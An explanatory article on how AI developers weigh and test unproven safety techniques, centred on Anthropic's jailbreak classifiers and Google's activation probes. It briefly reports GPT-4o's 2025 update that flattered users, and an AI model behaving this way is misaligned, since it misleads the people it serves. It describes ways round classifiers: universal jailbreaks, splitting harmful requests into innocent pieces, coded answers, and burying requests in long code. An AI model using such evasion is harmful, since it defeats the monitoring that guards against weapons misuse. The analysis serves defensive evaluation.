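# How AI developers decide whether to adopt unproven safety techniques

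## The decision and the stages of testing

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. These models sometimes cause harm, for example by giving a stranger working instructions for making a poison or by following an order hidden in a web page. A safety technique is any change to a model, its training or the software around it that is meant to reduce harm. Some techniques change what the model learns, while others leave the model unchanged and add a separate component, most often a classifier, which is a model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless.

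Most techniques start as research results. A team finds that its method stopped some share of attacks on a test set. The developer then knows that the method works in the laboratory, but not how much harm it will prevent among real users, and often not how much it will cost. Someone at the company must still decide whether to adopt it, reject it or pay for another test.

Health services face the same decision about new drugs and devices, and much of the theory comes from them. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial for health economists, describes two options besides approving or rejecting a treatment. A health service can approve it while researchers collect more data, or wait for the data before deciding. AI developers have the same two options. Some make part of the decision in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers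 require which safeguards. Some write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers still need to estimate how well the technique works to write either document.

### What a technique takes away

Researchers call the burden of using a safety technique its safety cost, or the alignment tax. It can include extra computing, lost speed or quality, wrongly refused requests, staff time and delay. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of safety through training data, argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when this tax is low, and it counts the difficulty of fitting a method into an existing training process as part of the tax.

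Extra computing is the easiest overhead to measure. Engineers count the added operations per request and express them as a percentage of what the unprotected model uses. An activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal values a model has already computed, adds almost nothing, while a second language model that reads every exchange can add a great deal. Many developers therefore build a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little computing screens everything and passes only doubtful items to one that uses more. If the first classifier uses 1 unit per request, the second uses 20, and 5% of requests reach the second, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units. Engineers need to measure delay separately, because a classifier that must read a whole answer before the user sees any of it causes a longer wait than one that reads as the model writes, even if both use the same amount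 of computing.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the loss in quality as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. A model that falls from 71 to 69 has lost two points. The result depends heavily on which tests are in the set. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, finds that studies of the "alignment tax" use the term for different measurements. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

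General tests also miss almost all false positives, which are harmless requests that a system wrongly refuses. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares safety costs across languages, points out that ordinary harmless questions rarely set off a model's safety mechanisms. A model can therefore keep its full score on them and still refuse a toxicologist's legitimate questions. To catch this, the study uses over-refusal tests, collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. On live traffic, a developer can count refusals, but the count includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. When harmful requests are rare, most refusals are mistaken. For example, if one request in 100,000 is harmful and a classifier refuses one in 1,000, at least 99 of every 100 refusals are mistakes.

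Most of the staff time a technique requires goes to reviewing the cases it flags. *ShadowBench-MCP* (2026) compared two defences for AI agents that choose among outside software tools, using 48 cases of which 14 needed blocking. One defence blocked 8 of the 14 and sent only those 8 to review. The other blocked all 14 but sent 21 cases to review, 7 of them harmless, so catching the last 6 required 13 extra reviews. The sample is too small for the exact rates to carry over to a real product, but the pattern is common. Finally, if a technique delays a product, the value the product would have produced in that time is lost, and developers usually have to estimate it.

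### Why the benefit is harder to measure

The benefit of a technique is the product of three numbers: how often somebody would otherwise have caused harm, what share of those cases the technique stops, and how bad each case would have been. Laboratory tests help estimate only the second number.

Many of the harms that worry developers are rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a failure happens once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of showing it, but a billion requests will produce about a thousand cases.

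When people cause harm deliberately, the share of it that a technique stops also changes once the technique is in use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's defences, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) assume that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that worked before. A measurement of that share therefore applies to the attacks in use at the time. Accidental harms are easier in this respect, since a hidden software fault does not adapt to the technique.

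Developers also lack a record of the harm that a safety technique prevents. If a classifier blocks a request for a nerve-agent recipe, the log records the request but not what would have happened without the block. The person may have been a novelist, or may have found the recipe elsewhere an hour later. By contrast, a customer who is wrongly refused complains or cancels, and the developer sees it. This pushes decisions against adoption, because opponents of a technique can usually cite figures from real use, while supporters have to rely on estimates.

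### From offline tests to full release

Developers reduce the uncertainty by testing a technique in stages. Each stage is closer to real use than the last, and failure would have more serious consequences. Few techniques go through every stage.

Developers first test a technique offline, running it on fixed sets of prompts before any user encounters it. These tests are cheap, repeatable and safe. Developers also do most of their red-teaming at this stage, paying or inviting people to try to make the system fail. A red-teamer's best result is a universal jailbreak, one method that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Red-teaming is the main source of evidence about determined attackers, because a developer cannot wait for real attacks and count the damage. It measures how many hours or attempts an attack takes, but not how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

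Within limits, developers can use a small offline test to forecast risk across many more prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a given prompt draws out a harmful answer, rather than asking once and recording a yes or a no. This probability is often small but above zero even for prompts that the model nearly always refuses. The highest probabilities rise regularly with the number of prompts. After a logarithmic transformation they lie close to a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest values and then extend. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from only 900, 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value, which is useful for telling a negligible risk from a serious one. But the method relies on the test prompts resembling those in real use, and the misuse experiments simulated attackers who do not adapt.

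Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past traffic. They take old conversations, cut each off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Because the prompts are real, the measured rates are informative about actual use, and the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. However, the method tests only one reply at a time, and it is hard to reconstruct the files and websites that a model had access to in the original exchange. People may also use a more capable model in new ways that no old conversation contains. A replay can also be too small to catch rare failures. The paper's example is a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million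 conversations, which a replay of 1 million would probably miss.

In a shadow deployment, the technique runs on live traffic but only records what it would have done. This suits classifiers especially well, and Anthropic ran its new classifiers this way for a month to learn how often they would refuse ordinary users. Hospitals call the same procedure a silent trial, and it can reveal a failure before doctors rely on a model. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructed kidneys in infants. On the usual scale, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, whose doctors could not see its predictions. The developers traced the drop to differences in the patients' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets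 of patients.

Silent testing cannot show how people will react to a technique. *TRIAGE*, a review of evidence for medical AI, describes the same limit: silent use can reveal that inputs have shifted or that a model's confidence has drifted, but only a trial in which people see the output can measure changes in decisions and outcomes. Similarly, a shadow deployment of a jailbreak classifier gives a good estimate of its false positive rate but very little evidence of how well it protects against attacks, because it has not yet refused any attackers and so has given them no reason to try something else.

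The technique first acts in a limited pilot, a release to a small group of users before the rest. The developer can now see complaints, workarounds and the load on reviewers, and can watch each case closely. The users are often volunteers, who may be more careful or more curious than the average customer. Jones and colleagues warn about this stage specifically, because a model may look safe throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information at full scale.

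A pilot has no comparison group, but a randomised live test, which software companies call an A/B test, does. It assigns live requests or users by chance to a version with the technique or one without. Any difference beyond chance can then be attributed to the technique, so this is the best available way to measure how a safeguard affects satisfaction, speed and use. Rare harms are harder to measure because they require very large tests. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 requests and a technique halves it. With a million requests in each group, the developer expects ten cases against five, a gap that chance alone produces quite often. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% standard of significance, the test needs nearly five million requests in each group, and somebody has to recognise every case. If the harm is grave, the test also raises a moral problem, because half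 of the traffic goes without protection for the sake of the comparison.

A randomised test can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update was released despite offline evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the company relied on the quantitative results. Those results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had also added such ratings to the model's training. Flattery earns good ratings, so the test shared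 a bias with the training it was supposed to check. OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to block future launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good, and planned an opt-in "alpha" pilot for some releases.

The last stage is full release, with a way to restore the old version. OpenAI finished its April 2025 rollout on a Friday and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some companies automate this step. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial design in which a new version handles perhaps a tenth of live traffic and the system automatically restores the old one if measured quality falls. Automatic rollback responds only to what the monitors measure, and user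 ratings would not have triggered it in OpenAI's case.

### When to adopt and when to test

The simplest rule is to adopt a technique if p × B > C, where p is the probability that it works in real use, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the loss of safety from adopting it, whether or not it works. The expected net benefit is p × B − C.

A hypothetical classifier has a 15% chance of working (p = 0.15), would bring a benefit of $50 million if it works (B = 50), and costs $10 million to adopt (C = 10). Adopting it untested has an expected value of 0.15 × 50 − 10 = −2.5, or a loss of $2.5 million, so a developer who must decide today should reject it. Adoption would break even at a probability of C/B = 0.2, slightly above the classifier's 0.15.

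The developer could also test the classifier before deciding. The value of information is how much a test is expected to improve the outcome of the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of perfect information as the expected net benefit of choosing the best option once the truth is known, minus the expected net benefit of the best option on present knowledge. In the example, a perfect test has a 15% chance of showing that the classifier works, in which case the developer would adopt it and gain 50 − 10 = 40 million. Otherwise the developer would reject it and lose nothing. The expected value with the test is 0.15 × 40 = 6 million, against 0 for rejecting the classifier today, so perfect information is worth 6 million. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* explains, for medical tests, that this figure is the most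 that further research can be worth to the decision, so no test of this classifier justifies spending more than 6 million.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the classifier works. The probability that the classifier works and passes is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the probability that it is useless but still passes is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, so the total probability of a pass is 0.29. After a pass, the probability that the classifier works is 0.12 / 0.29, or about 0.41. That is well above the break-even point, so the developer adopts the classifier. After a fail, the probability that it works drops to about 0.04, and the developer rejects it.

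| Course of action | Result if the classifier works (15%) | Result if it does not (85%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt untested | +40 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Perfect test, then decide | +40 | 0 | +6 |
| Test that is right 80% of the time, then decide | +32 | −2 | +3.1 |

The imperfect test is worth 3.1 million before subtracting its price. A less accurate test may be worth nothing. If the test is right less than about 59% of the time, even a pass leaves the probability below 0.2, so the developer rejects the technique whatever the result, and the money spent on the test is wasted. The guide to these methods stresses that information has value only if it can change the decision. Plenty of testing in practice would fail that condition.

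The rule's weak point is B, the benefit. If B were 100 instead of 50, adopting the classifier untested would gain 5 million, and estimates of the harm from a chemical attack, for example, differ by far more than a factor of two. Not everyone weighs cost and benefit equally, either. A disproportion test, for instance, lets a company decline a safeguard only when the cost far outweighs the benefit.

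### Delay and the way back

Tests take time, and the technique prevents no harm while they run. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, a paper on testing chemicals for toxicity, therefore weighs a test's duration along with its price and the uncertainty it removes. If the classifier will be useful for two years, with benefit and cost spread evenly over that time, a six-month test leaves three quarters of the period, and its value falls from 3.1 to 2.3.

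Delay does more harm when a technique already looks worth adopting. If p rose to 0.3, adopting the technique untested would gain 5 million. Testing first, with the same 80% test, would gain 8.2 million if the result came immediately, about 6.2 million if it took six months, and 4.1 million if it took a year. With a one-year test, the developer would therefore do better to adopt the technique untested.

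So far, the choice has been final. Suppose instead that the developer adopts the original classifier (p = 0.15) immediately, finds out after six months of use whether it works, and switches it off if it does not. A failure now costs a quarter of 10 million, or 2.5 million. The expected value of adopting untested rises from −2.5 million to 0.15 × 40 − 0.85 × 2.5, or about +3.9 million, and the break-even probability drops from 20% to about 6%. A reversible choice can rest on weaker evidence because the developer pays for a mistake only until somebody notices it. If 8 of the 10 million went on equipment that nobody could resell, the expected value would again be negative, at about −1.2 million. The tutorial on survival data also recommends waiting when the irrecoverable costs are large or a decision is hard to undo.

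The calculation assumes that six months of use will show whether the classifier works, but for rare harms it may show nothing. Someone has to keep testing after adoption, when there is less incentive to do so. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a proposal for evaluating surgical robots, calls early adoption a "research killer" because the drive to gather more evidence and the commercial interest in it fade once a technology is in routine use.

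Reversibility also depends on what the developer is adopting. Adding a classifier to a product that is already on sale is easy to undo, and the worst result is usually that customers are irritated for a while. Releasing a new product because an unproven classifier is supposed to make it safe is harder to undo, since withdrawing the product does not reverse an attack already carried out with it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this kind of choice for a whole economy. Each sector can switch to a powerful new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as time passes without a disaster. They assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the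 technology. A developer with an untested classifier cannot rely on that assumption, because it will learn little by waiting unless it uses the time for testing.

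## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, from prototype to production

Between 2024 and early 2026, Anthropic took one technique through almost all of these stages. It uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Claude is already trained to refuse such requests, but people regularly find jailbreaks that get around this training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They aimed in particular to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to most of a long list of questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be much less useful to them.

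### A prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic

The constitution in the title is a list of rules in ordinary language about which subjects are harmful and which are harmless. For example, explaining school chemistry is harmless, while purifying restricted chemicals is harmful. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes harmful and harmless questions and answers. Software then translates and rephrases them and rewrites some in the form of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from the results. If Anthropic becomes worried about another kind of weapon, it can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

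The prototype had two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for Claude's answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the second classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. Because the classifier didn't have to wait for the full answer, users could still see the text arrive word by word.

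Anthropic then paid people to try to break it. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, it invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. A second language model compared each answer with those of an unprotected model and counted it as a success if it held at least half as much detail. Over two months the participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, and sent in 113 reports. None of the reported methods got the model to answer all ten questions. When an answer had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, the best participant got answers to only six questions, even with all of that person's reports combined. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through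 after the classifier had triggered.

Anthropic had set the thresholds almost entirely for protection, and the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. No company could sell a product that refused so much. The test was still worth running because it could have changed the decision. If people had found a universal jailbreak even against a system this strict, Anthropic would have had good reason to drop the approach. They did not, so Anthropic next had to find out how much of the protection would remain at an acceptable refusal rate.

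### The revised version and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues lengthened the list of harmless subjects, built the classifiers from a smaller model, and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under ceilings set in advance. On one public collection of real conversations, for instance, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point. Under this rule, developers don't have to estimate the value of preventing an attack, but they still have to choose the ceilings.

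In automated tests of the revised version, about 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. These classifiers enforced rules about chemical weapons only. With the same improvements but the broader CBRN rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how many subjects the rules cover.

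No red-teamer had attacked this version, so the evidence about protection and the evidence about drawbacks came from different systems. Anthropic gathered some of the missing evidence through a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get past a set of classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. The 339 people who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total and used more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

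Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. An automatic grader gave them immediate feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers against new methods. But the prizes were small compared with what a well-funded group might spend. The successful jailbreak shows that the prototype's clean record was a poor guide to how secure a usable version would be. It does not prove that the cuts in refusals weakened the protection, because the challenge and the earlier bounty differed in their questions, participants and length.

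### Switching on the safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts safeguards into levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) applies once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explains that it also applies when the danger is uncertain, until the company has established that a model is sufficiently far below that point.

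Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not finished deciding whether the model crossed the capability threshold for those safeguards, and such evaluations take longer the closer a model gets to the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. The company said it might remove the safeguards if they turned out to be unnecessary. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

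Anthropic had made most of this choice earlier, after launching Sonnet 3.7, which did not need ASL-3. It decided then to put the stricter safeguards on its next top model whether or not the evaluations were complete by launch. It wanted the safeguards working before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them. The need for practice is a fairly strong reason in the case of a classifier, because false positives show up quickly.

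Anthropic judged its safeguards by whether they put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to harm, and did not try to calculate an expected benefit. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that nobody can yet use real-world statistics to estimate the risk of AI-assisted CBRN attacks, or state the expected damage with confidence. The company therefore had no usable figure for B in the simple rule p × B > C. It still compared B with C, without numbers, when it considered a stricter reading of its own policy. That reading would have required it to block every path or stop every attack, and Anthropic rejected it partly because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits.

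Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast assumed that the company would learn of jailbreaks quickly and could then retrain its classifiers. To find jailbreaks, it relied on a standing bounty of up to $26,000 and on contractors who watch public forums and black markets. In one trial, staff generated variations on the earlier half of a set of recorded attacks and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days.

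In the same trial, such retraining made the classifier worse for people with advanced biology questions. It wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Averages over all traffic barely reflect this, because few people ask such questions. Anthropic lets organisations with a legitimate need apply for an exemption from the classifiers, but vetting each application by hand takes staff time.

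Anthropic had weaker evidence of protection for the version it released than for earlier versions. Most of the human red-teaming had involved larger classifiers with a higher false positive rate, and Anthropic acknowledged that the released version might be less robust. In automated tests using attacks that had beaten an early version of the system, the release candidate blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. Anthropic also opened a bounty programme that month, with prizes of up to $25,000, for jailbreaking the updated classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic, 2025). The programme ran until 18 May, four days before the release, and then moved to Opus 4. The bounty and other tests found several working jailbreaks, most of which gave badly degraded answers, and Anthropic said it had effective remedies for them.

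Under the policy, Anthropic cannot sell a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards without them, so the decision about the classifiers was also a decision about releasing Opus 4. The release would be harder to reverse. Anthropic needed the classifiers to sell Opus 4, whether or not they prevented any attacks, so it had an interest in finding them good enough. Outside partners tested parts of the system, but Anthropic itself interpreted the standard and judged whether it had met it.

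### How the January 2026 system works

Further testing showed that the two-classifier design was vulnerable because each classifier saw only half of the exchange. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expected people to find disguises that lowered performance less.

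Anthropic made three changes. The first was an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message and then checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A coded answer that looks like a cooking tip is easier to recognise beside the request that set up the code. However, the exchange classifier used a larger model than the small one that had checked answers in the old system, which increased the computing power needed for the safeguards by half.

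The next design was a cascade, in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one read every exchange and passed roughly 10% of them on to it. The first classifier never refuses an exchange itself, so a high rate of false alarms is acceptable. Because it runs on everything, it accounts for about 77% of the cascade's computing at these rates. The cascade needed 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. More than half of that saving came from a newer, more efficient main classifier, which would have cut computing to a third on its own.

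An activation probe then cut the extra computation needed for the first stage to almost nothing. The probe reuses numbers that each of Claude's layers already produces as it processes a token. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results into a single score, z, which is high if the exchange looks harmful. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion. Google has built similar probes for its own models.

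Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If the probe had to predict the label at every token, it would learn to give high scores to harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token in training in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and τ is a constant that they set to 1. The averaging prevents one odd word from setting off an alarm. With this weighting, a token with an averaged score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for low scores during the harmless opening of a harmful answer, but penalizes it heavily for a confident alarm in an exchange that is harmless throughout.

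In the final system the probe watches every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, an external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With a refusal threshold of zero, the exchange would go through even though the probe had flagged it. The combination helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming, the probe and a classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of classifiers that needed more compute. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though equal weights did nearly as well. A more serious limit is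 that the test used saved attacks, so it did not measure performance against attackers who adapt. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did.

### What the shadow deployment measured

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Meanwhile, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious failure, which the researchers define as an attack that gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

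Anthropic's public announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The comparison is weak because the two figures measure different things. The first is the increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the second is the share of individual requests that the classifiers flagged in a month of traffic. A conversation can contain many requests, so the same classifier would produce a higher rate by the first measure than by the second. The rules, the Claude models and the users also differed, and the original increase of 0.38 percentage points was not statistically significant.

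Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison in their paper. They rebuilt the old two-classifier design for CBRN weapons and measured it alongside its successors:

| Version | Claude model in red-teaming | Computing (old design = 100) | Live requests refused | Serious failures | Chance of so few failures without any improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, two classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | – |
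| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.25 |
| Cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.11 |
| Final system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.15 |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, but the comparison is approximate. According to an appendix to the paper, the refusal rates come from the first week after each version went live, while the main text bases the final system's rate on the month in shadow. In either case, the versions handled different traffic. All the rates also include correct refusals. The final system refuses 14 more requests per 100,000 than the cascade did, but it needs about an eighth of the computing.

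The saving in compute is by far the largest change and the one best supported by the measurements. The announcement says the final system adds roughly 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Part of that drop comes from calculating the new figure for Opus 4, which takes more compute to run, so the same addition is a smaller percentage. On a common scale, the final system still uses about 28 times less compute than the old design.

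### How much the failure counts can prove

The last column of the table does not come from the paper. It follows from the failure counts and a standard calculation. The old design failed 13 times in 695,000 attempts. If the final system were no better, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and the red-teamers found one. A gap of that size can easily be luck. To allow for the uncertainty in the old rate too, take the 14 failures on the two systems together. The final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 attempts, or 22.2%. If the systems were equally weak, each failure would have a 22.2% chance of falling on the final one, and the probability that at most one of the 14 did so is

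0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

The same calculation gives 0.25 for the exchange classifier and 0.11 for the cascade. None of the three newer versions meets the usual standard of 0.05 on its own. Pooled, they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, which lowers the probability to about 0.045. The best guess is still that the newer versions improved on the old one, since all three failure rates are less than half of its rate. But the claim that the final system is the most robust of the four is based on a single failure. If one more attacker had succeeded, its rate would have been higher than that of the exchange classifier or the cascade.

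The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Attackers work on one idea for days, and a few attackers account for most successes, as the public challenge showed. Adding or removing one unusually good participant could change these counts considerably.

Other differences between the campaigns could have pushed the rates either way. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and the marking scheme. These changes should have made failures easier to find, except perhaps for the new questions. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so fewer people may have submitted attacks that answered six or seven, which count as serious failures. It also stopped counting attempts against participants'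 credits. If people then made more casual attempts, the number of failures per thousand would fall without any gain in protection.

Attack times were mixed. Four universal attacks on the old design took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one on the exchange classifier took 100. These attacks only had to elicit half the detail an unprotected model would give. Serious failures of the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the final system's only failure took 30. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty in which nobody succeeds therefore does not rule out success by a more determined group.

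More testing could have settled the matter. If red-teamers had also made 695,000 attempts on the final system and kept finding failures at the same rate, they would have found three or four. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance would then have been between 1% and 2.5%. At the pace of the actual campaign, the extra testing would have taken about 4,400 more hours.

The extra hours would probably not have been worth buying. The final system was much cheaper to run than the old design and refused fewer requests, so Anthropic needed to know only that its protection was not clearly worse. The existing counts come close to showing that. Leaving aside the differences between the campaigns, they rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate more than about one and a half times the old one. A stronger result would have improved the paper without changing the decision. The choice in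 May 2025 was harder because Anthropic had to compare the classifiers with having none. The size of the benefit mattered for that choice, and failure counts cannot measure it.

### Later attacks and a deliberate return to more refusals

The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI had both already attacked versions of Anthropic's system, and outside researchers kept testing classifiers of this kind in 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a study from the institute, describes a new class of attack that beat the safeguards in use at two companies, which it does not name in its account of the disclosure. Both companies reproduced the attack and began work on countermeasures. The study argues that the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers and that no single patch will remove it.

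Anthropic changed direction on refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model has the same underlying abilities as Claude Mythos, which the company had kept from the general public because of its skill at hacking. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, expecting many false positives, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. For computer security, it set a much larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch, which means the classifiers deliberately block a wider band of requests that are probably harmless. The classifiers sort security requests into four groups, from plainly malicious to plainly benign, and Anthropic says they block a large fraction even of the second safest group, which includes searches for flaws that other models can already find.

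Users noticed the stricter safeguards immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" set them off, although the same question later got a normal answer. After years of work to bring refusals down to one in 2,000, Anthropic had chosen to raise them again for a more capable model. This is consistent with the simple rule, since a developer should accept a larger C if B, the harm that the classifier may prevent, grows with the model's abilities. Anthropic also made mistakes less disruptive by having a less capable model answer the questions that the biology classifiers flag, so a student with a harmless question gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

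## Google's probes and the explicit weighting of errors

Whereas Anthropic limited false positives by setting ceilings in advance, Google gave each kind of error a weight and used the weights to decide how strict its classifier should be. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) includes the weights and the results for an earlier set the team had abandoned, so outsiders can see both the trade-off the team chose and one it rejected.

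The classifier is an activation probe that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. It checks users' messages to Gemini, Google's family of language models, but not Gemini's answers. Cyberattacks are a difficult subject for any classifier because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 could be planning another break-in, but is far more likely to be a student or a security engineer.

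### Why earlier probes failed on long inputs

Google could have used a second language model to monitor every request, but a monitor about as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of the service. According to Kramár and colleagues, a probe that reuses Gemini's internal activations costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Existing probes failed on long inputs. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, enough for several entire codebases. To test the probes, the researchers hid harmful requests among software files, at the start, at the end or just before the last codebase. A simple linear probe missed 99% of these attacks.

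The simple probe fails because it averages the scores of all tokens. If the 50 tokens of a malicious request score +4 each and harmless tokens score −1, the request alone averages +4. When 900,000 tokens of ordinary code follow it, the average falls to (200 − 900,000) / 900,050, or about −0.9997, which is almost the same as for harmless code. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, has a milder form of the same problem and missed 88% of the long attacks. Even if each malicious token counted a thousand times as much as a harmless one, the 50 malicious tokens would carry only about 5% of the total weight.

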